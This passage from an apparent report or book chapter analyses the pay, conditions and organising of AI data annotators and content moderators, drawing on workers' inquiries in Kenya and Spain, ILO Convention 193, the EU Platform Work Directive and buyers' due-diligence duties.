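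Speakers could bargain better if they controlled access to their recordings together. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried this. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them. Others may use them only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and return any benefits to the Māori people.

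Under Te Hiku's licence, money goes to the community as a whole, while Karya pays royalties to individuals according to their hours. Te Hiku can also turn down buyers it distrusts, but Karya's workers have no evident way to do this. Te Hiku's approach depends on people who will donate their voices to keep a language alive, and on an organisation they already trust to decide for them. Chandrika, who was using her earnings to help pay off a medical loan, needed wages within days more than a say over future buyers. Karya could keep paying for recordings as it does now and also let elected speakers of each language approve later sales.

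Even a well-run community can control only the recordings it holds. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its speech recogniser Whisper lists more than 1,300 hours of audio identified as Māori in the training data, all collected from the internet.

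## Data workers who research and organise

Karya's founders decide what its workers earn and who may buy their recordings. Elsewhere, data workers have begun to investigate their own employers and set up organisations to demand changes, as Mechanical Turk workers did earlier through Turkopticon. These groups have documented conditions at firms that disclose little, but so far they have won few improvements.

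### Workers' inquiry

In 1880 Karl Marx published a questionnaire of about a hundred questions for French workers, on subjects from workshop ventilation to strikes. He argued that only workers could describe their conditions with full knowledge. Italian activists and sociologists revived the idea in the 1960s. The method, known as workers' inquiry, has a political as well as a scientific aim, because people who investigate their workplace together may also start to organise.

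The Data Workers' Inquiry applies this method to AI. Milagros Miceli, who analysed annotation instructions with Julián Posada, runs it with colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin and the DAIR Institute, a research organisation. Data workers join as "community researchers", choose their own questions, interview colleagues and decide how to present the results. The project pays them and provides editors, and its website collects donations for them and their communities. The site lists 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, while the project covers nine countries.

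The results include reports, comics, podcasts and films. According to FES, a German political foundation, Alexis Chávez, a Venezuelan, wrote that Mechanical Turk paid him in gift cards, which he could turn into usable money only through complicated exchanges. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a content moderator from Ethiopia, described colleagues in Nairobi who took dangerous drugs to cope with the violence they watched every day. They may have been more willing to admit this to someone who had done the same job than to a visiting academic. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former moderator and a clinical psychologist, designed a mental health programme for data workers.

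The project does not claim to be neutral, and describes its method as a way to turn hidden labour into a "politicized site" for producing knowledge. This does not make a worker's account of her own contract less credible, but people who are content with their jobs are less likely to volunteer for such a project.

### Apple's annotators in Spain

*This is Capitalism* (Data Workers' Inquiry, 2026) is about people in Spain who annotate language data for Apple. Its author, Luciana, has done this work for several years at an international outsourcing firm, and she draws on her own experience and interviews with colleagues. She describes the job as monotonous and futile, with impossible productivity targets.

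Her most specific complaint is that the firm pays people differently depending on the language market they work on, which she says is illegal. Suppose two annotators in the same office check transcripts with the same software and targets, one in German and the other in Portuguese. If the German speaker earns more, the firm could answer that German speakers are harder to recruit in Spain. The Portuguese speaker could reply that the job is identical and that, because most people annotate in their first language, paying by language is close to paying by national origin. A court would have to examine who does which work and whether recruitment explains the difference in pay.

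Higher pay would not make the German speaker's job secure. Like Karya's Kannada speakers, she would still be easy to replace if many other people in the local labour market spoke the language.

Luciana blames Apple for much of the pressure, writing that it plays outsourcing firms off against each other to get cheaper training data. This part of her account is less certain, because annotators see their targets and payslips but rarely the contract between their employer and its client. It is plausible, though, since the largest technology companies commonly buy data work from many suppliers at once.

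Luciana and her colleagues have refused work, protested individually, gone to court, acted collectively and joined unions. She calls these efforts "small stones in a powerful gear mechanism" and asks the public and policymakers for more support. She says employers take advantage of vague laws and weak enforcement. If so, a new right to equal pay would help annotators little unless inspectors or courts enforced it.

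Local enforcement can't keep a client from leaving. Economía Digital's *TransPerfect ejecuta un ERE para 266 trabajadores* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the outsourcing company TransPerfect was cutting 266 of its 1,054 jobs in Spain, 208 of them in Barcelona, after losing a contract to train Apple's AI. Luciana's biography does not name her employer, which may be a different company.

### The map of African data work

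Moderators in Kenya formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary for the Inquiry, Mathenge connects the union's creation with problems at Sama, where Daniel Motaung had lost his job after trying to organise colleagues. From August 2024 to March 2025, the union worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss NGO, on the study *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Five members of the union's committee co-wrote it.

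The partners met online every week. They first listed the companies that union members had worked for or knew about, then searched those companies' websites for offices and clients. Unlike most annotation projects, this one depended on what particular workers knew, because firms change their names, use several at once or describe annotation as "call centre services". An outsider searching for annotation companies would miss many of them.

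The map shows 17 firms, which serve mainly North American and European clients. Ten have active operations in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Others, such as Toloka AI, hire Africans online without opening local offices.

The map is much more reliable about where firms operate than about how many people they employ. It lists Africashore as having 3,047,956 employees, which would make it a larger employer than Walmart. The figures of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya look like the worldwide totals of their parent groups.

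For the second part of the study, the partners wrote a questionnaire together, adjusted the pay brackets to local salaries, and sent it out through the union's network. Eighty-one people answered at least some of it. Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. (The study reports 42 rather than 47, apparently leaving out the five who earned under $100.) Forty-four per cent said their contract required more than eight hours a day, and 61 per cent said they worked that long.

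According to the study, data workers object to the conditions of the work rather than the work itself, and want employers to recognise it as a skilled occupation and pay for it accordingly. This conclusion draws on the union's position and its members' accounts. The questionnaire covered contracts, hours, pay and problems at work, but the published results include no question about whether people would choose the job again. Some would not, and Roukaya al-Hammada named her inquiry into Syrian refugees in Lebanon after one such statement, "If I had another job, I would not accept data annotation tasks".

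Whether workers want to leave data work or stay on better terms still matters for policy. Training for other jobs might be the best help if they mainly wanted to leave, but if they want to stay, closing an outsourcing centre after a scandal takes away something they value.

The study explains the demand for skilled status using the philosopher Axel Honneth's idea of a "struggle for recognition". Honneth argues that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on whether others value their work. The study lists adaptability and mental resilience among the skills that employers overlook, and suggests that even availability for long hours can count as one. Treating resilience as a skill could backfire, because an employer might recruit people who seem able to endure disturbing material instead of reducing how much of it they see.

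### What 81 answers can show

Workers' accounts are strong evidence of how managers control them. A moderator in the study described nine-hour days with five-minute breaks. A manager, who also worked nine hours but had an hour of breaks, said he had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day on his team. Together, the accounts show how pressure passes from a target to a supervisor and then to a moderator. Their value as evidence doesn't depend on a large sample, and a contract or quota sheet could confirm them.

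The answers are weak evidence of how common each problem is, because workers who have a problem may be more likely to respond. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. Suppose, for example, that 300 of a firm's 1,000 workers fear reprisals, and 10 per cent of them answer a union's survey, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The union would get 30 answers from frightened workers and 14 from the rest, so 68 per cent of respondents would report fear when the true share is 30 per cent.

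The bias could also run the other way, because the most frightened employees may not dare to answer. Sixty-seven of the 81 respondents were unemployed when they took part. Most of those who named an employer had worked at Sama, and nearly all who gave a location lived in Kenya. Only 21 had done any data labelling, and 18 of them were also moderators. The paper lists most of these limits and describes the study as exploratory. The union survey of American data workers had a similar self-selection problem, though it reached twice as many people.

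Employers could settle many of these questions by publishing contract lengths and pay. Workers can obtain some evidence themselves, since European data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which may include performance scores and logged hours. Campaigners weaken their case when they use unsuitable numbers to make up for missing evidence. For example, EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025), a guest article by the German group SUPERRR Lab, repeats Brookings' mistake of treating the World Bank's range for all online gig workers as a count of data workers.

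### The Data Labelers Association

Joan Kinyua and other Kenyan annotators founded the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi. By October 2025 it had about 800 members, according to the AFP report *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025). In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up more members and help them tell their stories.

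*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) lists the association's main demands as better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Michael Geoffrey Asia, its secretary general, had himself experienced the lack of mental health services and the harsh confidentiality agreements. He spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job secretly posing as a sex chatbot, with an algorithm assigning his next character. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and later wrote about the chatbot work for the Data Workers' Inquiry.

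The association also planned to publish a code of conduct for the major labelling platforms in October 2025. Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation, so a code can give journalists, buyers and lawmakers a standard for judging platforms. But platforms can ignore it, as most companies could ignore the Dynamo guidelines for academic requesters.

So far the association's achievements have been in recruitment, research and publicity. It has not announced an agreement with a platform or a negotiated pay rise. It has begun to examine how outsiders use its members' experiences. ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) advertises a webinar on this subject, which the association organised with the Planetary AI Lab for 23 October. The subject matters for organising because reporters tend to choose the most shocking stories, and a worker whose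 main problem is late payment may conclude that the association is for someone else.

AFP calls the association a "labour group", and Kenyan law treats associations and trade unions differently. Under the Labour Relations Act, an employer must recognise a registered union for collective bargaining once the union represents a simple majority of the staff it is entitled to recruit. An agreement between them becomes enforceable when the labour court registers it. An employer does not have to negotiate with an ordinary association, however many of its staff belong.

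An association has more freedom than a union over whom it admits, which suits this industry. The Act treats unions as organisations of employees, so freelancers on platforms such as Remotasks would struggle to form one. An association can bring them together with office staff from several firms. Including the freelancers means giving up the right to bargain for the office staff, a right the freelancers would not have had anyway.

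The African Content Moderators Union says problems with the Kenyan authorities have kept it from registering as a union and from getting independent funding. Several of its spokespeople say the industry has blacklisted them, and at least three have no stable job.

### Short contracts and confidentiality

High turnover makes it hard for a union to reach a majority. Suppose an outsourcing firm has 1,000 staff and a union recruits 60 of them every month. If members stay for a year on average after joining, membership levels off at 60 × 12 = 720, well over half the staff. If they stay for three months, it levels off at 60 × 3 = 180, and the union never qualifies for recognition.

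In the African survey, 15 of the 63 people who gave the length of their contract had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of those 15 had worked at Sama. Of the 55 who answered a question about renewals, 20 reported at least three. Each time a contract ends, a manager can get rid of an organiser by not renewing it, without dismissing anyone, and the worker would have to prove why it wasn't renewed.

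Confidentiality agreements add to the problem. Two thirds of those who answered the question about problems at work listed strict agreements as one. If annotators at two outsourcing firms can't say which client they work for, they may not discover that they do the same job for the same company for different pay. An injured worker may also be afraid to describe the material to a lawyer or therapist.

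Clients have good reasons for some secrecy. People recorded by Meta's glasses would not want annotators to share the footage. But an agreement can protect recordings and unreleased products while leaving workers free to discuss their pay, hours and health. This change is one of the association's more realistic demands because it would not raise a client's costs much.

Organising is also harder for freelancers because they may never meet. Someone who labels images at home has to find colleagues online, often in another country with different laws. A platform can also close an organiser's account without warning, and she may then lose contact with everyone she knew through it.

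### Why a strike may not worry the buyer

A strike puts pressure on a client only while the client can't get the work done elsewhere. In 2023, Sama had about 50 times as many applicants as the Data Labelers Association had members in 2025, and its training was short. If every member had worked at Sama and gone on strike, the firm could have started replacing them within two weeks.

The client can also leave the firm altogether. In Barcelona, about 2,000 people who moderated Facebook and Instagram for a Meta contractor lost their jobs when their site closed. Tot Barcelona's *Els tentacles de Meta centren el judici per l'acomiadament* (2026) reports that the former staff argue the mass dismissal was unlawful and was meant to avoid improvements in pay. The High Court of Catalonia heard the case in September 2026 but did not rule immediately. According to Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears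 case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026), the workers' union estimates the impact at around €90 million, which comes to about €45,000 for each person dismissed.

If the former staff are right, they lost their jobs partly because they asked for more money. Even if the court finds another reason for the closure, it shows staff at Meta's other suppliers what they could lose. Workers at Covalen in Dublin, who train AI and provide other services for Meta, still went on strike in January 2026. SOMO reports that they wanted union recognition, higher wages, and better leave and redundancy terms. Asking for better redundancy terms is sensible when Meta may leave, because severance pay would still help the workers once striking no longer gave them leverage.

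Other Spanish suppliers have lost clients. Eurofound, an EU agency that records large job cuts, reports that TDCX planned to dismiss up to 141 of about 270 people in Barcelona in 2026 after TikTok and LinkedIn ended their contracts. Two months later, Majorel announced about 770 redundancies in Zaragoza and Barcelona, including many TikTok moderators. Nothing suggests that organising caused either set of cuts, but they show how often a supplier's staff risk losing their jobs, even in a country where employers must consult workers before mass redundancies.

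### A dispute that brought money

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers ran chatrooms for the internet company AOL without pay. They eventually protested and brought a class action, which settled for $15 million in 2011, as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* recounts. If 20,000 people had shared the money equally, each would have received $750 before legal fees.

AOL could easily replace its volunteer moderators, but this did little to weaken their claim for payment, because the claim concerned work they had already done. Scale AI's $12.5 million settlement in California also covers past work. Being easy to replace weakens a strike much more, because a strike depends on the buyer's need for future work.

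Lawsuits have other drawbacks. The AOL money came many years after the work, and compensation for past work doesn't raise future wages. The volunteers could also sue AOL directly, whereas an annotator's claim may be against an intermediary with no money left. For workers still in their jobs, the contract that Google Help staff negotiated with Accenture is a better model, because its guarantees of notice and severance pay are in place before a dispute begins.

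### Unions in several countries

Moderators in Spain, Kenya and Ghana have taken legal action against Meta over working conditions and psychological harm, according to the AFP report that Casilli reproduces. In April 2025, unions from several countries launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi, with support from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. The alliance gives people who moderate for the same few companies a way to coordinate their demands.

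Suppose a client divides its work equally between suppliers in three countries. If the staff of one supplier strike, the other two must each do 50 per cent more to cover the lost work, which they might manage with overtime and quick hiring. If the staff of two suppliers strike together, the third must do three times its usual work. The client would then have a strong reason to negotiate, at least until it found a fourth supplier.

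Coordinating such a strike would be difficult. Many countries restrict strikes in support of another employer's workers, and staff in a poor country might reasonably want the extra work. Annotators also often don't know who the client is. The African map could help because it links two suppliers, Hugo and Sigma AI, to Google and Meta, so organisers can begin to work out which other workers a client might ask to replace the strikers.

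## The 2026 platform work convention and rules for buyers

In June 2026, governments, employers and unions agreed on the first international treaty about platform work at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. The treaty, Convention 193, gives freelancers on task platforms some rights that Mechanical Turk workers never had, such as a written explanation when software cuts off their access to work. It places no duties on an AI developer that buys labels through another company's platform.

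Delegates adopted the convention on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### What the convention requires

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to digital labour platforms. It defines these as companies or people that use digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. The work can be entirely online, and the workers can be employees or self-employed. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, concludes from the negotiating record that a website that only carries job advertisements would not count as a platform. De Stefano is a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

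A government can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them would cause substantial problems. It must consult employers and workers first and give the ILO its reasons. A country that wants to attract labelling platforms might try to exclude online microwork.

The convention requires governments to make sure that platform workers' employment status is classified correctly, "guided mainly by the facts relating to the performance of work". A platform therefore can't decide a worker's status by writing "independent contractor" in its terms. But the convention does not presume that anyone is an employee, so a worker may still have to prove that they are one. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* warns that the convention's article on employment status leaves a lot of room for national interpretation.

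Governments must also ensure that platforms pay what they owe on time and in full, and explain any deductions. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, if their country has one. For self-employed workers, a government only has to "give consideration" to such a rule. A country could therefore ratify the convention without setting a minimum for a freelancer who earns $1.77 an hour, the median in one calculation for Mechanical Turk.

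Before people start work, platforms must tell them about any automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. If such a system makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. Workers can also ask for a review if the system withholds money they are owed, suspends their account or ends their engagement.

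The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews. Although the text doesn't say so directly, De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to reverse the decision, since software would probably repeat its first answer. Employers' and workers' representatives negotiated this article in private, so courts will have little record of what they meant.

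Under the convention, governments must prohibit platforms from closing accounts on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". De Stefano argues that this also rules out arbitrary closures, and that "suspension" includes quietly blocking someone's access to tasks. Both interpretations favour workers, and a court could reject either. No article requires platforms to give notice or severance pay.

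A country that allows intermediaries must decide which duties belong to them and which to the platform. It must apply the convention to platforms and intermediaries that operate on its territory and to people who work there. The law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern a worker's terms, but national laws and other treaties can set a different rule.

The convention takes effect 12 months after two countries register their ratifications, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. For each later country, it takes effect 12 months after that country registers. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to ask for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Argentina had abstained and had yet to decide, according to Perfil's *Con participación argentina, la OIT impulsa un convenio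 para trabajadores en plataformas* (2026).

MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu point out in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the convention will not directly affect American law. Most of the intermediaries SOMO counted are headquartered in the United States, but these companies would still have to follow the rules for their workers in countries that ratify it.

### What three data workers would gain

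Suppose three data workers live in countries that have ratified the convention and written it into national law without adding anything.

The first worker labels images at home in Nairobi, as a freelancer on an open task platform. A requester rejects a batch of her tasks, and her approval rate falls below the 95 per cent that most tasks on the platform require. The platform's software now hides those tasks from her, so she could ask the platform why she has lost access.

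She might not be able to get the rejections reviewed. The right to a review covers money that is due, and if the platform's terms let requesters refuse to pay for rejected work, she may be owed nothing. The right also might not apply if the requester rejected the batch by hand instead of using an automated system. She has no right to a minimum wage unless she can show that she is really an employee.

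The convention would help her more if the platform's software closed her account by mistake, as apparently happened to hundreds of American Mechanical Turk workers in 2024. She could then ask for an explanation and a review. If the platform left Kenya altogether, as Remotasks did, she would probably gain nothing, because managers usually make that kind of decision and leaving a country is not obviously unlawful.

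The second worker is an annotator at an outsourcing firm, with an employment contract and a manager who hands out the work. He already has a right to the minimum wage. The convention may not cover him, because there may be no digital labour platform involved if a client just orders 50,000 tasks a day from his employer. It would cover him if the firm supplied staff to a platform, as outside vendors do for Microsoft's UHRS. His government would then have to decide whether the vendor or Microsoft was responsible for things such as his safety.

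A union could also argue that an outsourcing firm is itself a platform if its software assigns tasks and scores staff automatically. The definition allows this argument, and governments could settle it when they write national laws.

The difference matters for people who label disturbing material. Under the convention, platform workers may stop work without "undue consequences" if they reasonably believe it puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano applies this right to online workers exposed to harmful content. An annotator outside the convention would have to rely on national safety law for the same protection. The convention does not stop a client from cancelling its contract with an annotator's employer, even if the annotator is covered.

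The third is a doctor in Germany who writes scoring rubrics for a marketplace in California. She earns far more than the minimum wage, so the gaps in the rules on pay hardly affect her. The convention would give her the right to see, correct and erase the personal data the marketplace holds, subject to data retention laws, although European law already gives her similar rights. If a manager cancelled her project and offered her nearly identical work for 24 per cent less, as some Mercor contractors said happened to them, the convention would probably not help her.

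Her main difficulty would be enforcing her rights. Suppose the marketplace owes her $600 and her contract requires arbitration in California, which would cost her $5,000. The convention favours German law but also takes "the contractual arrangements" into account. De Stefano argues that the contract can't make a remedy inaccessible, because another article provides for workers to have easy access to effective ways of resolving disputes. If a German court disagreed, she would have to give up the $600.

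An applicant rejected by an AI interviewer might have even fewer rights, because the convention defines a platform worker as someone "employed or engaged to work", and the marketplace never engaged this applicant.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The doctor may get more from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, which each member state must write into its own legislation. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Under a legislative text published by the Council of the European Union, work done entirely online counts as platform work.

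The directive differs from the convention mainly in who has to prove a worker's status. If the facts show that a platform controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. An annotator in Lyon who can't negotiate her price, must follow detailed instructions and has software recording her screen might have enough evidence of control to trigger the presumption. The platform would then have to show that she really runs her own business, and it holds much of the relevant evidence in its records.

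How much the convention helps an annotator will depend on where she lives. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article about Germany, explains that earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, while the final version lets each country set the conditions. The same annotator could count as an employee in one country and a freelancer in another.

The directive is also stricter about automated decisions. The convention lets workers ask for a review after software has suspended them, whereas under the directive only a person can decide to suspend or dismiss them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.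 If the survey is typical, roughly one worker in seven had lost access despite doing nothing wrong.

An employee who approves every suspension the software suggests would defeat the purpose of this rule. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the people who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority for the job. A platform that gives one person 500 suspensions to approve in a day would struggle to show that they had examined each one.

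The directive's rules on personal data protect freelancers as well as employees. Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* lists data that platforms may not process, including private conversations and anything that predicts union activity. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for talking to each other. This could be one of the directive's most useful provisions for annotators who work at home and have never met a colleague, because they would no longer have to find each other through social media.

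Few of these rights exist in national law yet. On 3 December 2026, the day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that 23 member states had missed it. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, "Only four countries met the deadline"). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft, so the doctor can't yet use the new rules against the marketplace.

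The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Fines may speed up the legislation, but they don't compensate workers for the protection they missed.

| Question | Convention 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove employment status? | Each country decides | The platform, once the facts show control |
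| Do self-employed workers get a minimum wage? | Governments must consider it | No, unless they turn out to be employees |
| Who can suspend an account? | Software can, but the worker can ask for a review | Only a person |
| Where does it apply? | In countries that ratify it | To work done in the EU |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not in force | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |

The directive does little for the annotators in Spain who prepare language data for Apple, because their outsourcing firm already employs them. It does nothing for an annotator in Nairobi, even if every label she produces goes to a company in Paris.

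### Due diligence by large buyers

Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, could apply to that company. It requires large companies to look for serious harm to people in their supply chains, prevent it and help to put it right. It covers suppliers of services as well as goods, so an AI developer would have to consider the firms that label its data. The rights it protects include a living wage for employees and an adequate income for the self-employed, which goes further on pay than Convention 193.

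The EU adopted the law in 2024 and narrowed it in early 2026, before companies had to comply. The original version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and the revised version raises those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU are covered if they earn more than €1.5 billion a year within it. Companies have until July 2029 to comply.

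Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each earn well over that amount in Europe. Sama was far too small to have duties under this law, but Meta would have had to consider conditions at Sama as part of its supply chain. A young AI developer with €500 million in European sales has no duties under the law, even if investors value it at many times that sum and it buys more labels than Microsoft does.

Companies may concentrate on the parts of their supply chains where serious harm is most likely. If a company also buys minerals and factory-made electronics, those parts may not include annotation. Annotators and their unions could influence where companies concentrate by documenting conditions, as the African Content Moderators Union did with its map of suppliers.

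The 2026 changes also removed a common EU rule on when victims could sue. An annotator in Kenya would have to find a basis for her claim in the national law of a European country. The long dispute in the Kenyan courts over Meta's liability shows how hard it is to hold a supplier's client responsible. Regulators can still fine companies that neglect their duties.

The law could also harm the people it is meant to protect if a buyer responds to bad news by ending its contract. After workers described the private recordings from Meta's glasses, Meta ended its contract and more than a thousand people lost their jobs. A regulator should therefore ask what a buyer did to improve conditions before ending a contract and how much notice it gave.

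### Voluntary standards and disclosure

Some buyers have accepted standards that no law requires. In 2022 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, published guidelines for companies that buy data work. Under the guidelines, buyers should pay every worker more than the local living wage, run a pilot before starting a project, choose suitable workers, test the instructions, and give workers a regular way to ask questions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried the guidelines in its own research projects.

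The pilot matters for pay as well as quality. Suppose a requester expects a task to take two minutes and pays 50 cents, or $15 an hour. If the pilot shows that workers need five minutes, the real rate is $6 an hour, and the requester has to pay $1.25 per task to keep the rate at $15. The living wage is the hardest part to apply through an intermediary because the client may not know what the annotators receive, as *AIMS.au* found.

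Fairwork, the research project that visited Sama in 2023, checks employers from outside. It awards up to two points each for fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama's score rose from 0 to 5, which is better evidence of improvement than a company's own announcement because Fairwork's researchers checked the changes with some workers. But the score didn't cover Meta's behaviour, and the longer contracts Sama introduced gave workers little protection once Meta left.

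AI developers' own standards for suppliers are often vague. *Decoding Alignment* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic says it will work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. The statement doesn't specify a wage or name the platforms, so an annotator who earns $3 an hour can't tell whether her employer is breaking a promise to Anthropic.

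American labour law gives buyers a reason not to specify pay and benefits for their suppliers' staff, because a company that does so may count as a joint employer and may then have to bargain with the staff's union. Google introduced a $15 minimum wage for its US suppliers' staff in 2019 and dropped it in 2024. Dropping it also made Google less likely to count as a joint employer. A general duty on all large buyers would partly solve this problem, because the more careful companies would no longer stand out for setting a minimum wage for suppliers' staff.

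The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Its first edition, in 2023, included seven criteria on data labour, including wages, where workers live and how the developer protects them. The ten developers met 17 per cent of these criteria on average. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition, when training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The criteria and the companies changed between editions, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

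More disclosure would make other rules easier to enforce. If a developer named its suppliers and published their median hourly pay, counting waiting time as work, journalists and unions could compare the figure with workers' payslips. Convention 193 requires governments to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", and a platform might cite this protection to keep such figures secret. De Stefano argues that platforms can't use it to withhold what workers need to know about their own conditions, but his argument does not clearly extend to the names of clients.

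### Cost, flexibility and enforcement

Employers object that such rules raise costs, so companies will move the work to another country or give it to a model. This is a serious risk for routine labelling. Suppose an hour of annotation is worth $4 to a requester, who pays $2. If the law sets a minimum of $3, the requester still gains $1 and has no reason to stop buying. But if a model can do the same work equally well for $2.50, the requester will switch to it, and the annotator will lose her income.

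The estimates for Mechanical Turk suggest that requesters had considerable power to keep pay below what the work was worth to them. Where that is true, pay can rise without making the work unprofitable. Companies have also moved work many times without any new labour law. Remotasks left Kenya and Meta ended its contract with Sama even though labour standards were low. The risk of relocation is greater under the EU directive, which protects only people working in the EU, than under a convention that many countries have ratified.

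Explanations and reviews should cost platforms much less than a minimum wage would. A review that takes half an hour of a $20-an-hour employee's time costs $10. That could be more than a platform earns in a year from someone who does a few tasks, so the platform might stop admitting casual workers if everyone needed a review. But if one account in 100 needs a review each year, the average annual cost is 10 cents per account.

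Contractors have their own objection, which is that they could lose control over their hours if they became employees. Krista Pawloski chose Mechanical Turk partly to care for her son, and many of the women in the West Bengal trial could work only from home. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* states that the treaty does not prohibit self-employment and is not meant to reduce flexibility. That is a better answer for the convention than for the EU directive, under which many people may become employees.

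Employment law usually lets people choose their hours, but it doesn't require companies to offer that choice. A platform that must pay for waiting time will probably limit how many people can log in at once. Some workers would then get steadier pay, while others would lose access at the hours that suit them. Governments could reduce this loss by focusing more on rights that don't depend on employment status, such as protection from arbitrary suspension.

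A third objection is that rules, whether laws or voluntary codes, change little if nobody enforces them. Spain introduced a law in 2021 to make food delivery riders employees. Social Europe's *EU Pushes to Reclassify Platform Workers But How Will Platforms React* describes how one company made superficial changes that left its control over riders largely intact. Workers, unions and inspectors knew about the problems, yet a year later nobody had penalised the company. Enforcement eventually became tougher. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo.

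Annotators are harder for labour inspectors to find than delivery riders because they work at home, and their platform may have no office in the country. The Czech Republic's draft law would partly address this by requiring platforms that employ people there to register with the state labour inspectorate, whatever country they are incorporated in (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). If the draft passes, its main rules should take effect on 1 January 2027. An inspector who receives a complaint from an annotator would then know which company to contact, but would still find it difficult to collect a fine from a company with no Czech assets.
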